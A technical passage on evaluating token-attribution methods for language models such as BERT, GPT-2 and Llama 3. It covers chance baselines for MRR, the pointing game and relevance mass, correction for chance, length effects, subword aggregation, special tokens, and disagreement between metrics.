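Under random scoring, the expected relevance mass on m evidence tokens in a sequence of n tokens is m/n. This is because the tokens' shares add up to 1 and each token has the same expected share, 1/n.

The table works these out for n = 8, the median length of GPT-2's inputs in the Wikipedia sentences that Arras and colleagues used.

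| Metric | Chance level | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, k = 1 | m/n | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Pointing game, k = 2 | 1 − C(n−m, 2)/C(n, 2) | 0.250 | 0.464 |
| MRR | The sum above | 0.340 | 0.491 |
| Average precision | [H_n + (m−1)(n−H_n)/(n−1)] / n | 0.340 | 0.434 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | m/n | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Relevance mass | m/n | 0.125 | 0.250 |

Random scores on an eight-token text give an MRR of 0.34, which could be mistaken for the result of a method that usually ranks the evidence third. MRR's chance level also falls more slowly than the other metrics' does as texts get longer. At 1,000 tokens it is 0.0075, compared with 0.001 for relevance mass.

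The average-precision formula covers the whole ranked list. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives the expected value for lists cut off at k, along with the variance, which measures how much random results vary around that value.

The formula for mass assumes that at least one token has a positive score, which may not hold if random scores can be negative. When positive and negative scores are equally likely, an example with n tokens has no positive score with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in 256 for eight tokens but one in four for two. If the evaluator scores such examples 0, the chance level for two tokens, one of which is evidence, is 0.375 instead of 0.5.

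### Checking the formulas against measured baselines

Arras and colleagues measured chance levels directly. They drew random scores between −1 and 1 for every token in their sentences, computed the metrics, and averaged over ten runs. BERT's inputs have 30 tokens on average and GPT-2's have 11. Putting those averages into the formulas gives values that are clearly too low:

| Inputs | Top-2 hit | MRR | Mass |
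|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, measured | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.040 |
| BERT, formula at 30 tokens | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| BERT, formula averaged over 18 and 42 tokens | 0.079 | 0.149 | 0.040 |
| GPT-2, measured | 0.277 | 0.360 | 0.151 |
| GPT-2, formula at 11 tokens | 0.182 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| GPT-2, formula averaged over 4 and 18 tokens | 0.306 | 0.358 | 0.153 |

The formulas are correct, but applying them to the average sentence length underestimates the average chance level. Chance levels fall steeply with length at first and then flatten out, so a sentence shorter than average raises the average chance level by more than one that is longer by the same amount lowers it. For example, sentences of 4 and 18 tokens have an average length of 11. Their chance levels for mass are 0.250 and 0.056, which average 0.153, while the chance level for a sentence of 11 tokens is 0.091.

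The lengths 4 and 18 are one standard deviation (7 tokens) below and above GPT-2's mean input length of 11. The BERT rows likewise use lengths one standard deviation (12 tokens) below and above the mean of 30. Using two lengths is a crude substitute for the full range, but it reproduces the BERT baselines almost exactly and comes within 0.03 of the GPT-2 baselines. The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes one evidence token per sentence, but 15% of GPT-2's subjects and 3% of BERT's consist of several tokens, which also raises the chance level.

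An evaluator should therefore compute the chance level of each example from its n and m, then average these levels. Drawing random scores instead adds noise when there are few sentences. Yin and Neubig report a random MRR of 0.718 for GPT-2 and 0.762 for GPT-Neo on the same set of pronoun sentences, and the gap is probably mostly sampling noise.

### Why BERT's inputs are longer

Arras and colleagues found that the metrics were generally higher for GPT-2 and Llama 3 than for BERT. They suggest that this is probably because the tokenisers and vocabulary sizes make BERT's inputs longer, and they point to the random baselines, which differ in the same direction.

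Input length affects the scores, but the tokenisers are unlikely to be the main reason the lengths differ. Llama 3's vocabulary is two and a half times the size of GPT-2's, yet both models' inputs average 11 tokens. BERT's tokeniser keeps 97% of subjects as a single token, compared with 85% for GPT-2's. If BERT's tokeniser were splitting the same text into nearly three times as many tokens, we would expect it to keep fewer subjects whole than GPT-2's does.

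A better explanation is that BERT, unlike GPT-2 and Llama 3, also receives the words after the verb, so most of its extra tokens come from extra text. Comparing the models on the same stretch of text would therefore remove this gap, while using a different tokeniser wouldn't.

### When random scores look excellent

Very short inputs produce the most misleading results. One of the BLiMP sets that Yin and Neubig used contains sentences like "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", where the model has to choose between "hasn't" and "haven't" and the only word before the verb is "Jeffrey". With one token to rank, every method has an MRR of 1, and with two, a random order averages 0.75. On this set, random attribution scores had an MRR of 0.853 for GPT-2.

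Contrastive erasure had an MRR of 0.836 there, which is slightly worse than random, although it would be a very good result on most benchmarks. On sentences like "Amanda was respected by some waitresses", its MRR was only 0.500, but this is the better result because random scores had an MRR of 0.378.

Averages over several sets can hide this. Over the eleven BLiMP sets, the average MRR for GPT-2 is 0.57 with random scores, 0.60 with ordinary erasure and 0.65 with contrastive erasure. Ordinary erasure therefore beat chance by only 0.03, and the contrastive version's lead of 0.05 over it was a large part of the 0.08 by which contrastive erasure beat chance.

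The same problem arises in inputs of any length when the evidence fills much of the input. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes it in satellite and aerial pictures, where a class such as forest can cover most of the image. Most of an arbitrary explanation's highest scores then fall on the evidence, so localisation metrics can't distinguish it from a meaningful explanation. The problem also affects hybrid text documents made mostly of sentences from the predicted class.

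### Mass thins out in long texts

Suppose an attribution method gives the single evidence token a score of 10 and every other token a score of 1. In a text of 11 tokens, the evidence has 10 / (10 + 10), or half, of the relevance mass. In a text of 1,001 tokens, it has 10 / (10 + 1,000), or 0.0099. The evidence ranks first in both texts, with ten times the score of any other token, so its share falls only because the longer text has more tokens.

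A similar dilution occurs in training-data attribution, which scores the documents a model was trained on instead of the tokens of its input. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a case where averaging scores over all the tokens in each document left the correct documents almost indistinguishable from the rest. With N correct documents per query, only 1% of them ranked in the top N. Discarding the irrelevant tokens prevented the dilution. An evaluator of token attributions can't simply do the same, because removing low scores before computing the mass sharpens the attributions and changes some methods' results more than others.

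The CLEVR-XAI results of Arras and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be. The pictures have 128 × 128 pixels, and the object in question covers 428 of them on average. When they kept only objects of at least about 1,000 pixels, mass accuracy rose as follows:

| Method | All objects | Large objects only |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |

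The gap between LRP and the plain gradient shrank from 0.36 to 0.09, and the plain gradient overtook integrated gradients. Arras and colleagues attribute the general rise to easier questions, because this selection removes small objects and many partly hidden ones.

Size alone could account for much of it. A mass of 0.49 on 428 pixels means an average pixel on the object scored about 36 times as much as an average pixel elsewhere. If that ratio stayed the same and the object grew to 1,000 pixels, its mass would be about 0.70. The same calculation for LRP gives 0.93. The estimate is rough because it treats the average picture as typical, but it shows that a mass score can rise by 0.2 without any improvement in the method.

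The ratio in that calculation is a useful supplement to RMA. It divides the average score of the evidence tokens by the average score of the other tokens, counting negative scores as zero. In the example with scores of 10 and 1, the ratio is 10 at both lengths. In the running example, it is 3.3 for Method A and 4.1 for B. It is infinite for C because no other token has a positive score. Since the ratio can be infinite, evaluators should report the median over examples instead of the mean.

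### Noise competes for the top rank

Adding low-scoring tokens to a sequence doesn't change the rank of the evidence. In practice attributions are noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of 10 scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 100 is 2.5 above, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

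Suppose that the evidence always scores exactly 3 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0, and that every other token's score is noise. The method is equally good at every length, but its results are not:

| Other tokens | Evidence ranks first | MRR | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 87.4% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 25.9% | 0.55 | 0.007 |

In a 1,000-token text, one or two other tokens typically outscore the evidence by chance. The pointing game counts this as a miss, so a method can look poor even when it ranks the evidence second or third out of a thousand. MRR falls less than the pointing game score, and relevance mass falls the most. Real noise may shrink in longer texts, or come mostly from a few punctuation marks, so these figures illustrate how length can lower scores but don't predict any particular method's results.

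### Correcting for chance

A simple correction puts scores with different chance levels on a common scale:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the method achieved. Random attributions score 0 on average, a perfect method scores 1, and a method worse than random gets a negative score.

Correcting scores for chance is an old idea in statistics. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) took it from the adjusted Rand index, a chance-corrected measure of how well two groupings of the same items agree, and applied it to the mean rank. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues extended it to MRR and top-k hits in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022). In link prediction, a model fills in a missing fact by ranking all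 the entities in a database, so the number of candidates corresponds to text length.

In a test of four models on four databases with between 14 and 40,559 entities, uncorrected MRR tended to fall as the databases grew. Corrected MRR did not, though it was somewhat erratic on the smallest database. The model TuckER had a higher uncorrected MRR on the database of 14 entities than on the one of 40,559, but a lower corrected MRR.

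Their appendix approximates the chance level of MRR by ln n / (n − 1), which is too low for short texts. At n = 8 it gives 0.297, but the exact value is 0.340. Attribution evaluations should use H_n/n instead, or the full sum when there are several evidence tokens. PyKEEN, the software library in which Hoyt and colleagues published their metrics, includes a function that computes the expected MRR from the number of candidates in each ranking.

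Arras and colleagues did not correct their scores for chance. The corrected values below are new calculations from their published scores and random baselines.

| Method and model | Metric | Score | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, smallest GPT-2 | Top-2 hit | 0.738 | 0.277 | 0.638 |
| AttnLRP, smaller BERT | Top-2 hit | 0.775 | 0.080 | 0.755 |
| LRP, smallest GPT-2 | MRR | 0.706 | 0.360 | 0.541 |
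| AttnLRP, smaller BERT | MRR | 0.705 | 0.149 | 0.653 |
| LRP, smallest GPT-2 | RMA | 0.367 | 0.151 | 0.254 |
| AttnLRP, smaller BERT | RMA | 0.260 | 0.040 | 0.229 |

The two MRRs are nearly equal before the correction. After it, AttnLRP on BERT is ahead by 0.11 because it had to identify the subject among far more tokens.

The correction also tests the suggestion that input length explains BERT's lower scores. It lowers the best MRR of any method from 0.718 to 0.669 on the smaller BERT, from 0.808 to 0.700 on the smallest GPT-2 and from 0.814 to 0.724 on the smaller Llama. This removes about two thirds of BERT's gap to GPT-2 but less than half of its gap to Llama. For the larger models, the best corrected MRR is 0.51 on the larger BERT, 0.77 on the largest GPT-2 and 0.65 on the larger Llama. Most of the gap between these models remains after correction, so something other than chance must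 explain it.

Scores can also be divided by chance, but the highest possible ratio then depends on the chance level. Hoche and colleagues report a 72% hit rate, which is about 18 times the 3.9% for a random token, and a perfect method would have reached about 26 times chance. On the "Jeffrey" sentences, where chance is 0.853, a perfect method would reach only 1.17 times chance. The correction gives 0.71 for Hoche's result, close to the uncorrected 0.72, because the chance level is near zero.

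Hoyt and colleagues also propose dividing the difference from chance by the standard deviation of random results. This measures how sure one can be that a method differs from chance, not how good the method is. On the smallest GPT-2, gradient×input has an MRR of 0.353, compared with an average of 0.360 for random scores. That average has a standard deviation of 0.002 across runs, so the method is 3.5 standard deviations below chance, but the difference of 0.007 has no practical importance. The variance formulas in Hoyt and colleagues' appendix also omit a division by the number of rankings.

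### Correct the average, not each sentence

An evaluator can correct for chance either after averaging the scores or on each example before averaging. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rank genes for laboratory experiments, adjusts each experiment by its own random baseline before averaging. Correcting each example separately can distort the comparison when texts are very short.

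In this example, one sentence has 2 tokens and another has 20, and each has one evidence token. Method J ranks the evidence first in the short sentence and second in the long one, and method K does the reverse, so both have an MRR of 0.75. The chance levels are 0.75 for the short sentence and 0.18 for the long one, which average 0.465. Correcting the average MRR for chance gives both methods 0.53. If each sentence is corrected before averaging, J scores 1 on the short sentence and 0.39 on the long one, for an average of 0.70, while K scores −1 and 1, for an average of 0.

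K gets 0 because second place out of two is the worst possible result, while second place out of twenty is good. This is somewhat reasonable, but the correction divides by 1 − chance, so a difference in the 2-token sentence counts more than three times as much as the same difference in the 20-token sentence, even though the shorter sentence is a much weaker test. For a one-token text, the correction is undefined (0/0).

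Correcting the average avoids this. It subtracts the same amount from every method's average score and divides by the same number, so it can't change the order of methods on a fixed set of examples. It is useful only for comparing scores between datasets, models or text lengths.

### Why to report by length

The correction removes the advantage that random scores have in short texts, but not the other effects of length. If the evidence token scores 10 and every other token scores 1, the corrected mass is 0.45 at 11 tokens and 0.009 at 1,001. In the noise example, MRR still falls from 0.99 to 0.55 after correction. Chance levels in long texts are so close to zero that subtracting them makes almost no difference.

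This also leaves unsettled whether LRP on GPT-2 or AttnLRP on BERT does better on relevance mass. LRP has the higher corrected RMA, 0.254 to 0.229. But AttnLRP is far ahead on the ratio of average scores, which is less sensitive to length. The published averages imply that an evidence token got about 8 times as much relevance as another token on BERT, and about 3 times as much on GPT-2. Both measures are legitimate, but RMA is better for judging how much of the explanation falls on the subject, while the ratio better reflects how strongly the method singles the subject out.

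A corrected score above zero doesn't show that a method is useful, so the positional baselines from the pointing game are still necessary. The correction also can't make different tasks equivalent. BERT's longer inputs contain words after the verb that may indicate its number, which changes the correct attribution.

The most informative remedy is to report results by length. For the agreement sentences, bands of 2–3, 4–6, 7–12, 13–25 and more than 25 tokens would be reasonable. The bands should be narrower at the short end, where chance levels change fastest. Chance MRR falls from 0.75 to 0.46 between 2 and 5 tokens, but only from 0.18 to 0.08 between 20 and 60. For each band, the evaluator should report the number of examples, the chance level and the uncorrected scores, so that readers can calculate the corrected ones. If the number of evidence tokens varies a lot, the evaluator should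 also group examples by the share of tokens that are evidence.

When models split text differently, the length bands should be based on word count, so that each sentence falls into the same band for every model. A method that leads in every band has an advantage that doesn't depend on the mix of sentence lengths in the dataset. If different methods lead in different bands, the overall average mostly reflects that mix.

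Longer sentences also tend to be harder for the model because they have more clauses and more attractors, so a fall in scores from one length band to the next isn't necessarily due to length. To separate length from difficulty, an evaluator can put the same unrelated sentence in front of every example, check that the model still chooses the right verb, and score the attributions again. This adds competing tokens without changing the grammar or the evidence.

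## Tokenisation, split words and special tokens

A tokeniser can change an explanation's score just by splitting the evidence word. For example, it might split "escutcheons" (the metal plates around keyholes) into "esc", "utche" and "ons". Suppose that in "The escutcheons on the old cabinet" a method gives each of these pieces 0.14, "cabinet" 0.20, "The" and "on" 0.10 each, and "the" and "old" 0.09 each, so the scores add up to 1.

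| What the evaluator ranks | Top item | Hit, k = 1 | Reciprocal rank | Relevance rank accuracy | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | cabinet | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.42 |
| Words, adding the pieces | escutcheons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Words, taking the mean or maximum | cabinet | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.19 |

The subject gets more than twice as much attribution as "cabinet", but the example is a miss at token level because no single piece of the subject outscores "cabinet". The token-level reciprocal rank is 1/2, below the 0.61 expected by chance with three evidence tokens among eight. If each word's score is the mean or maximum of its pieces' scores, the subject scores 0.14 and all the words together score only 0.72, so the relevance mass is 0.14 / 0.72 = 0.19.

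The token-level result also depends on how the method divides the word's score among its tokens. If "ons", which carries the plural ending, received the whole 0.42, the example would count as a hit and its relevance mass would stay the same.

Splitting other words can also change the subject's rank. If the tokeniser split "cabinet" in two and both pieces outscored every piece of the subject, the subject would rank third among the tokens, but second if each word were ranked by its highest-scoring token.

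### When to add, average or take the maximum

Adding the scores of a word's pieces makes sense when the token scores divide up the model's output, because the total is then the word's share of that output. This applies to LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, and to SHAP, which scores a token by its average effect when added to different subsets of the other tokens. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) adds SHAP scores within each word for this reason. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to whole sentences and to integrated gradients, under the usual assumption that tokens can be treated as independent. GECOBench (Wilming and colleagues) also adds the scores, so the score of "benchmark" is the sum of the scores of "bench" and "mark".

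Gradient norms aren't shares of the model's output, but Arras and colleagues point out that the L1 norms or squared L2 norms of a word's pieces can still be added to get the same measure for the whole word's gradient. Ordinary L2 norms can't be added this way, because two pieces with norms of 3 and 4 make a word with a norm of 5, not 7.

However, adding favours words with many pieces. Suppose every token in the "escutcheons" sentence gets a random score between 0 and 1. The subject would rank first 90% of the time with the sum, 38% with the maximum and 7% with the mean, compared with 17% if it were a single token. With random scores between −1 and 1, the sum would rank it first only 27% of the time, because negative pieces cancel positive ones. Adding therefore favours methods whose scores are never negative, such as gradient norm, when the evidence is split more often than the other words.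 Evaluators should aggregate their random baseline the same way as the methods' scores.

Taking the mean removes most of this advantage. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, compare 13 attribution methods on models that read a document's text, layout and image. They add up the scores within each word and scale the total down in proportion to the number of tokens, so that a word doesn't gain importance just by having more tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also averages token scores to get sentence scores.

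But the mean can hide a correct attribution. If "ons" has the whole 0.42 and the other pieces have 0, the mean is still 0.14 and "cabinet" still ranks first. The problem is worse for sentences, where one decisive word may be averaged with twenty irrelevant ones. Taking the mean also means that the word scores no longer add up to the output.

Scoring each word by its highest token score suits detection, which tests whether the method gave any part of the word a high score. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses this maximum to compare token scores with words that people marked as important. For the pointing game at k = 1, it gives the same result as scoring the tokens directly, provided every token in an evidence word counts as evidence, because the word with the highest maximum always contains the highest-scoring token.

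An evaluator may leave this choice to a software default without noticing. Inseq is a library for computing attributions, and its *aggregation functions* by default keep the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign. For pieces with scores of 0.30 and −0.40, this gives −0.40, while the ordinary maximum gives 0.30 and the sum gives −0.10.

The choice between the sum and the maximum doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores into one score for each worked example in a prompt, and found the same overall trend with both. But examples in a prompt are often similar in length, so summing would give longer ones little advantage. The choice may matter more when scoring words, because rare nouns and words like "the" differ much more in their number of pieces.

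### Scoring the whole word at once

Some methods can score a word directly, and the result may differ from the sum of its pieces. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, introduce a decomposition method that follows each token's contribution forward through the layers. They scored the prompts "Catalonia belongs to the continent of" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" in both ways:

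| Word | Scores of the pieces | Sum of the pieces | Scored as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| Danielle | −0.01, 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Darrieux | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 4.12 |

The total over each prompt is the same either way, apart from rounding, so the 1.05 that "Catalonia" loses goes to the other words. DePass uses a softmax to divide the output of each feed-forward neuron among the units, and merging two units changes every unit's share. LRP doesn't have this problem because it assigns relevance scores to individual numbers in the embeddings, and grouping these scores into tokens or words afterwards doesn't change them.

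With erasure, the difference can be larger. Removing "esc" leaves "utcheons", which looks plural, so the model may still prefer "are". The pieces' separate scores could then add up to much less than the effect of removing the whole word. Removing the whole word at once is better, and it takes fewer runs of the model.

Some evidence for this comes from speech. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that, on word-based tasks, methods that alter the input were much more reliable when they altered whole words than when they altered smaller segments and combined the scores afterwards. Zafar and colleagues make a similar argument about SHAP. Treating "escutcheons" as one unit reduces the number of possible subsets from 256 to 64, so the same number of model runs gives a more accurate estimate.

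### Pieces of opposite sign

When a word's pieces have opposite signs, relevance mass depends on whether the evaluator drops negative scores before or after adding the pieces. These two invented examples show that the order can move the result either way:

| Evidence word | Other words | Mass, dropping negatives first | Mass, adding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, −0.20 | 0.30 in total | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |
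| 0.30 | "cabinet" 0.30, −0.40; the rest 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |

In the second example, "cabinet" has a negative total score for "are". If the evaluator drops negative scores before adding up the word's pieces, its positive piece gets 43% of the mass, the same share as the evidence.

Adding the token scores first is better when they divide up the output, because the word's net contribution is then what matters. Wilming and colleagues instead rescale the token scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them, so no negative scores remain to cancel positive ones. With the ordinary maximum, the order makes no difference.

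### How often the evidence is a single token

In the agreement benchmark that Arras and colleagues built, most subjects are single tokens, but the share varies between models:

| Model family | One token | Two tokens | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2 | 85.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 | 89.4% | 8.8% | 1.8% |

BERT does not split the most subjects, despite having the smallest vocabulary of the three, probably because the benchmark's sentences are all in lower case. The BERT models tested use a lower-case vocabulary, while GPT-2's and Llama 3's tokenisers distinguish capitals and are more likely to split a name written in lower case.

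These shares give a rough idea of how much aggregation could matter. If aggregation moved the subject from second place to first in every sentence where the subject is split, MRR would rise by 0.075 for GPT-2, 0.053 for Llama 3 and 0.017 for BERT. On the smallest GPT-2, LRP leads AttnLRP by 0.072, so an aggregation rule that helped only AttnLRP could close that gap. That is unlikely, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on GPT-2 shouldn't count for much until the evaluator has checked it at word level. Merging the pieces of attractors and other words can also change the ranks, and the table doesn't cover those splits.

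Differences in token-level scores between models partly reflect their tokenisers. GPT-2's tokeniser splits more subjects than BERT's, and splitting a subject makes it easier for at least one evidence token to rank high.

One check is to keep only the sentences whose subject is a single token for every model. At least 71% would remain, even if no two models split the same subjects. But the remaining nouns would be the more common ones, so the check can't show how well a method handles rare nouns. With word-level scores, the comparison can use all the sentences.

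### Begin-of-text and other special tokens

Many models add tokens that aren't part of the text. Llama 3 adds one to mark the beginning, and BERT adds others for classification, separation and the blank to fill in. None of them can be evidence for a verb's number, but they can receive a lot of attribution. In Arras and colleagues' heatmaps of the five sentences where the smaller Llama model has the largest logit difference, ALTI-Logit gives high relevance to both the subject and the begin-of-text token, while AttnLRP concentrates relevance more on the subject.

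One likely reason is that the first token is often an attention sink. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to retrieve can put most of its weight on that token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention sinks keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

An evaluator can keep the special token, drop it from the ranking, or drop it and renormalise the remaining scores. Suppose the begin-of-text token scores 0.50, "keys" 0.20 and "cabinet" 0.15, and the other four words share the remaining 0.15.

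| Treatment | Hit, k = 1 | Reciprocal rank | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| Drop | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Drop and renormalise | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Dropping the special token changes the ranks, but it changes the mass only if the remaining scores are renormalised. The evaluator may do this unintentionally, because the RMA formula renormalises the scores if the token is removed first. If the code converts the scores to shares before removing the token, the mass stays at 0.20.

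This could explain part of ALTI-Logit's fall from an MRR of 0.808 on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.623 on the smaller Llama. Arras and colleagues required at least two ordinary tokens per input, and their shortest input has two tokens for GPT-2 but three for Llama 3, so they probably counted the begin-of-text token. If they also ranked it, it could have come first in up to three quarters of the Llama sentences, because the reciprocal rank in those sentences is at most 1/2 and the mean over all sentences is 0.623. Rescoring the same attributions without the begin-of-text token would show how much of the fall it explains.

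Other methods differ widely in how much attribution they give the start token. For "The capital of France is" with the answer "Paris", Hong and colleagues report a share of 35% for attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, and −2% for DePass. Integrated gradients gives the start token nothing when explaining "Paris", but 26% when explaining the continuation "known". Even without the start token, attention rollout can't rank the tokens in the "Paris" example, because the remaining five all score 0.13.

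The best default is to drop special tokens, renormalise the remaining scores, and report separately how much of the attribution the special tokens received. Without that figure, a method that gave 90% of its attribution to the begin-of-text token and the rest to the evidence word "keys" would appear perfect.

The evaluator should drop only the token's score and leave the token in the model's input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that removing it from a model trained with it greatly reduces performance. An erasure score for this token therefore mostly measures how much its removal degrades the model.

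Removing the begin-of-text token may also move the sink onto a real word. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the token to the 16th position and found sinks both there and at the first position. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* deleted the token instead of moving it, and found that the sink disappeared in a model trained with the token always first. Neither result supports deleting the token for an attribution test.

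*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models that never had such a token also have a sink at the first position. A method that only highlights the sink would get a hit whenever the evidence comes first, so evaluators should report results for those sentences separately.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes punctuation and formatting markers as well as special tokens, to reduce noise. That may suit its purpose, but in a comparison of methods it hides real errors, because a method that scores a comma highest has failed to find the subject. A comparison should exclude only the tokens that the model's software adds to the text.

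### From character positions to tokens

Evidence labels usually refer to words or character positions, so the evaluator must work out which tokens they cover. In "The keys to the old cabinet", counting from 0, "keys" starts at character 4 and ends just before character 8. Most tokeniser software can report each token's start and end positions in this form. A token running from a to b overlaps an evidence span running from c to d if a < d and b > c.

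Requiring a token to lie entirely inside the span is riskier. GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so its token for "keys" may run from character 3 to 8 when the word itself starts at 4. The rule would reject that token and leave the sentence with no evidence tokens.

The inequalities also need to be strict. Software often gives special tokens a start and end position of 0. If the evidence starts at character 0, as "Katherine" does, a test with "greater than or equal to" would mark the begin-of-text token as evidence. A method that puts half its relevance on that token would then wrongly get a high score.

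Searching for the evidence as a string causes other errors. A search for "key" also matches "monkey", and a search for a repeated word may find the wrong occurrence. Long texts also need a check that the software has not cut them off before the evidence. Ghosh's inputs, for example, stop at 256 tokens.

Sometimes a token only partly overlaps the evidence. If an annotator marks just the plural ending of "keys", the single token "keys" contains the marked letter and three others. Counting a quarter of the token's score as evidence would assume that relevance is spread evenly over the letters, which nothing in the model supports. It also wouldn't help with rank metrics, which need each token to be either evidence or not.

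A simpler rule is to count any overlap and extend the label to the whole word. Mihaila does this with human labels, counting every piece of a word as evidence if any piece is marked. The evaluator should note how often the rule enlarges a span, because extending a label from one letter to a long compound word makes the test easier.

### A word-level score beside the token-level one

Evaluators should report a word-level score alongside the token-level one. The token-level score shows how the method treats the units the model received, and it can be compared with published results. The word-level score better shows whether the method found the subject, which is what a reader wants to know. Evaluators should use the same definition of a word for all models, ideally the one used to label the evidence.

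The aggregation rule should also be the same for every method, even though the sum suits LRP and the maximum suits gradient norm. If both methods returned exactly the scores in the "escutcheons" example, using these different rules would give LRP a reciprocal rank of 1 and gradient norm 1/2, a difference due entirely to the rules. Erasure needs no rule if it removes whole words, but it should use the same words as the other methods.

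The sum is a good default when the comparison includes methods that divide the output among tokens, and the maximum is a useful check on the sum's bias towards long words. If the two rules rank the methods differently, the evaluator should compare the methods separately on sentences with a single-token subject and on sentences with a split subject. If a method leads only on the split-subject sentences, its lead may come from the aggregation rule.

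## When the metrics rank methods differently

In the running example, Method A scores higher than Method B on the pointing game and reciprocal rank but lower on relevance mass. Such reversals also occur in published comparisons. The 2025 study by Arras and colleagues is the best place to look for them because it scores the same attributions with four metrics.

### Five methods, six models, four metrics

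The table gives their full results for two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. ALTI-Logit has no BERT results because adapting it to BERT's architecture would have required a substantial redesign. Bold marks the best method for each model and metric.

| Metric | Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 hit | ALTI-Logit | – | – | **0.867** | **0.885** | 0.690 | 0.614 |
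| | LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| | AttnLRP | **0.775** | **0.641** | 0.705 | 0.779 | **0.884** | **0.885** |
| | Gradient norm | **0.775** | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| | Gradient×input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| MRR | ALTI-Logit | – | – | **0.808** | **0.852** | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| | LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
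| | AttnLRP | 0.705 | **0.580** | 0.634 | 0.658 | **0.814** | **0.764** |
| | Gradient norm | **0.718** | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| | Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| RMA | ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.342 | 0.402 | 0.288 | 0.266 |
| | LRP | 0.208 | 0.187 | **0.367** | **0.407** | 0.221 | 0.241 |
| | AttnLRP | **0.260** | **0.224** | 0.318 | 0.351 | **0.387** | **0.364** |
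| | Gradient norm | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
| | Gradient×input | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| PTA | ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.359 | 0.297 |
| | LRP | 0.339 | 0.408 | 0.445 | 0.392 | 0.244 | 0.231 |
| | AttnLRP | 0.376 | 0.383 | 0.408 | 0.384 | 0.382 | 0.326 |
| | Gradient norm | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| | Gradient×input | **0.497** | **0.513** | **0.565** | **0.608** | **0.512** | **0.514** |

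The first three metrics mostly agree. AttnLRP leads on both Llama models under all three, and gradient norm comes last there. Gradient×input comes last on BERT and GPT-2. Per-token accuracy gives a very different order, with gradient×input first on every model. (The paper's text names gradient norm as the best method on this metric, but its table doesn't support that.)

MRR and relevance mass put two methods in opposite orders in five cases:

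| Model | Ahead on MRR | Ahead on relevance mass |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Gradient norm over AttnLRP, 0.718 to 0.705 | AttnLRP, 0.260 to 0.245 |
| BERT large | Gradient norm over LRP, 0.551 to 0.521 | LRP, 0.187 to 0.177 |
| GPT-2 small | ALTI-Logit over LRP, 0.808 to 0.706 | LRP, 0.367 to 0.342 |
| GPT-2 XL | ALTI-Logit over LRP, 0.852 to 0.754 | LRP, 0.407 to 0.402 |
| Llama 3B | LRP over ALTI-Logit, 0.622 to 0.557 | ALTI-Logit, 0.266 to 0.241 |

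On three of the six models, the reversal changes which method comes first.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Take every pair of methods, count the pairs that both metrics put in the same order (p) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (q), and compute:

τ = (p − q) / (p + q)

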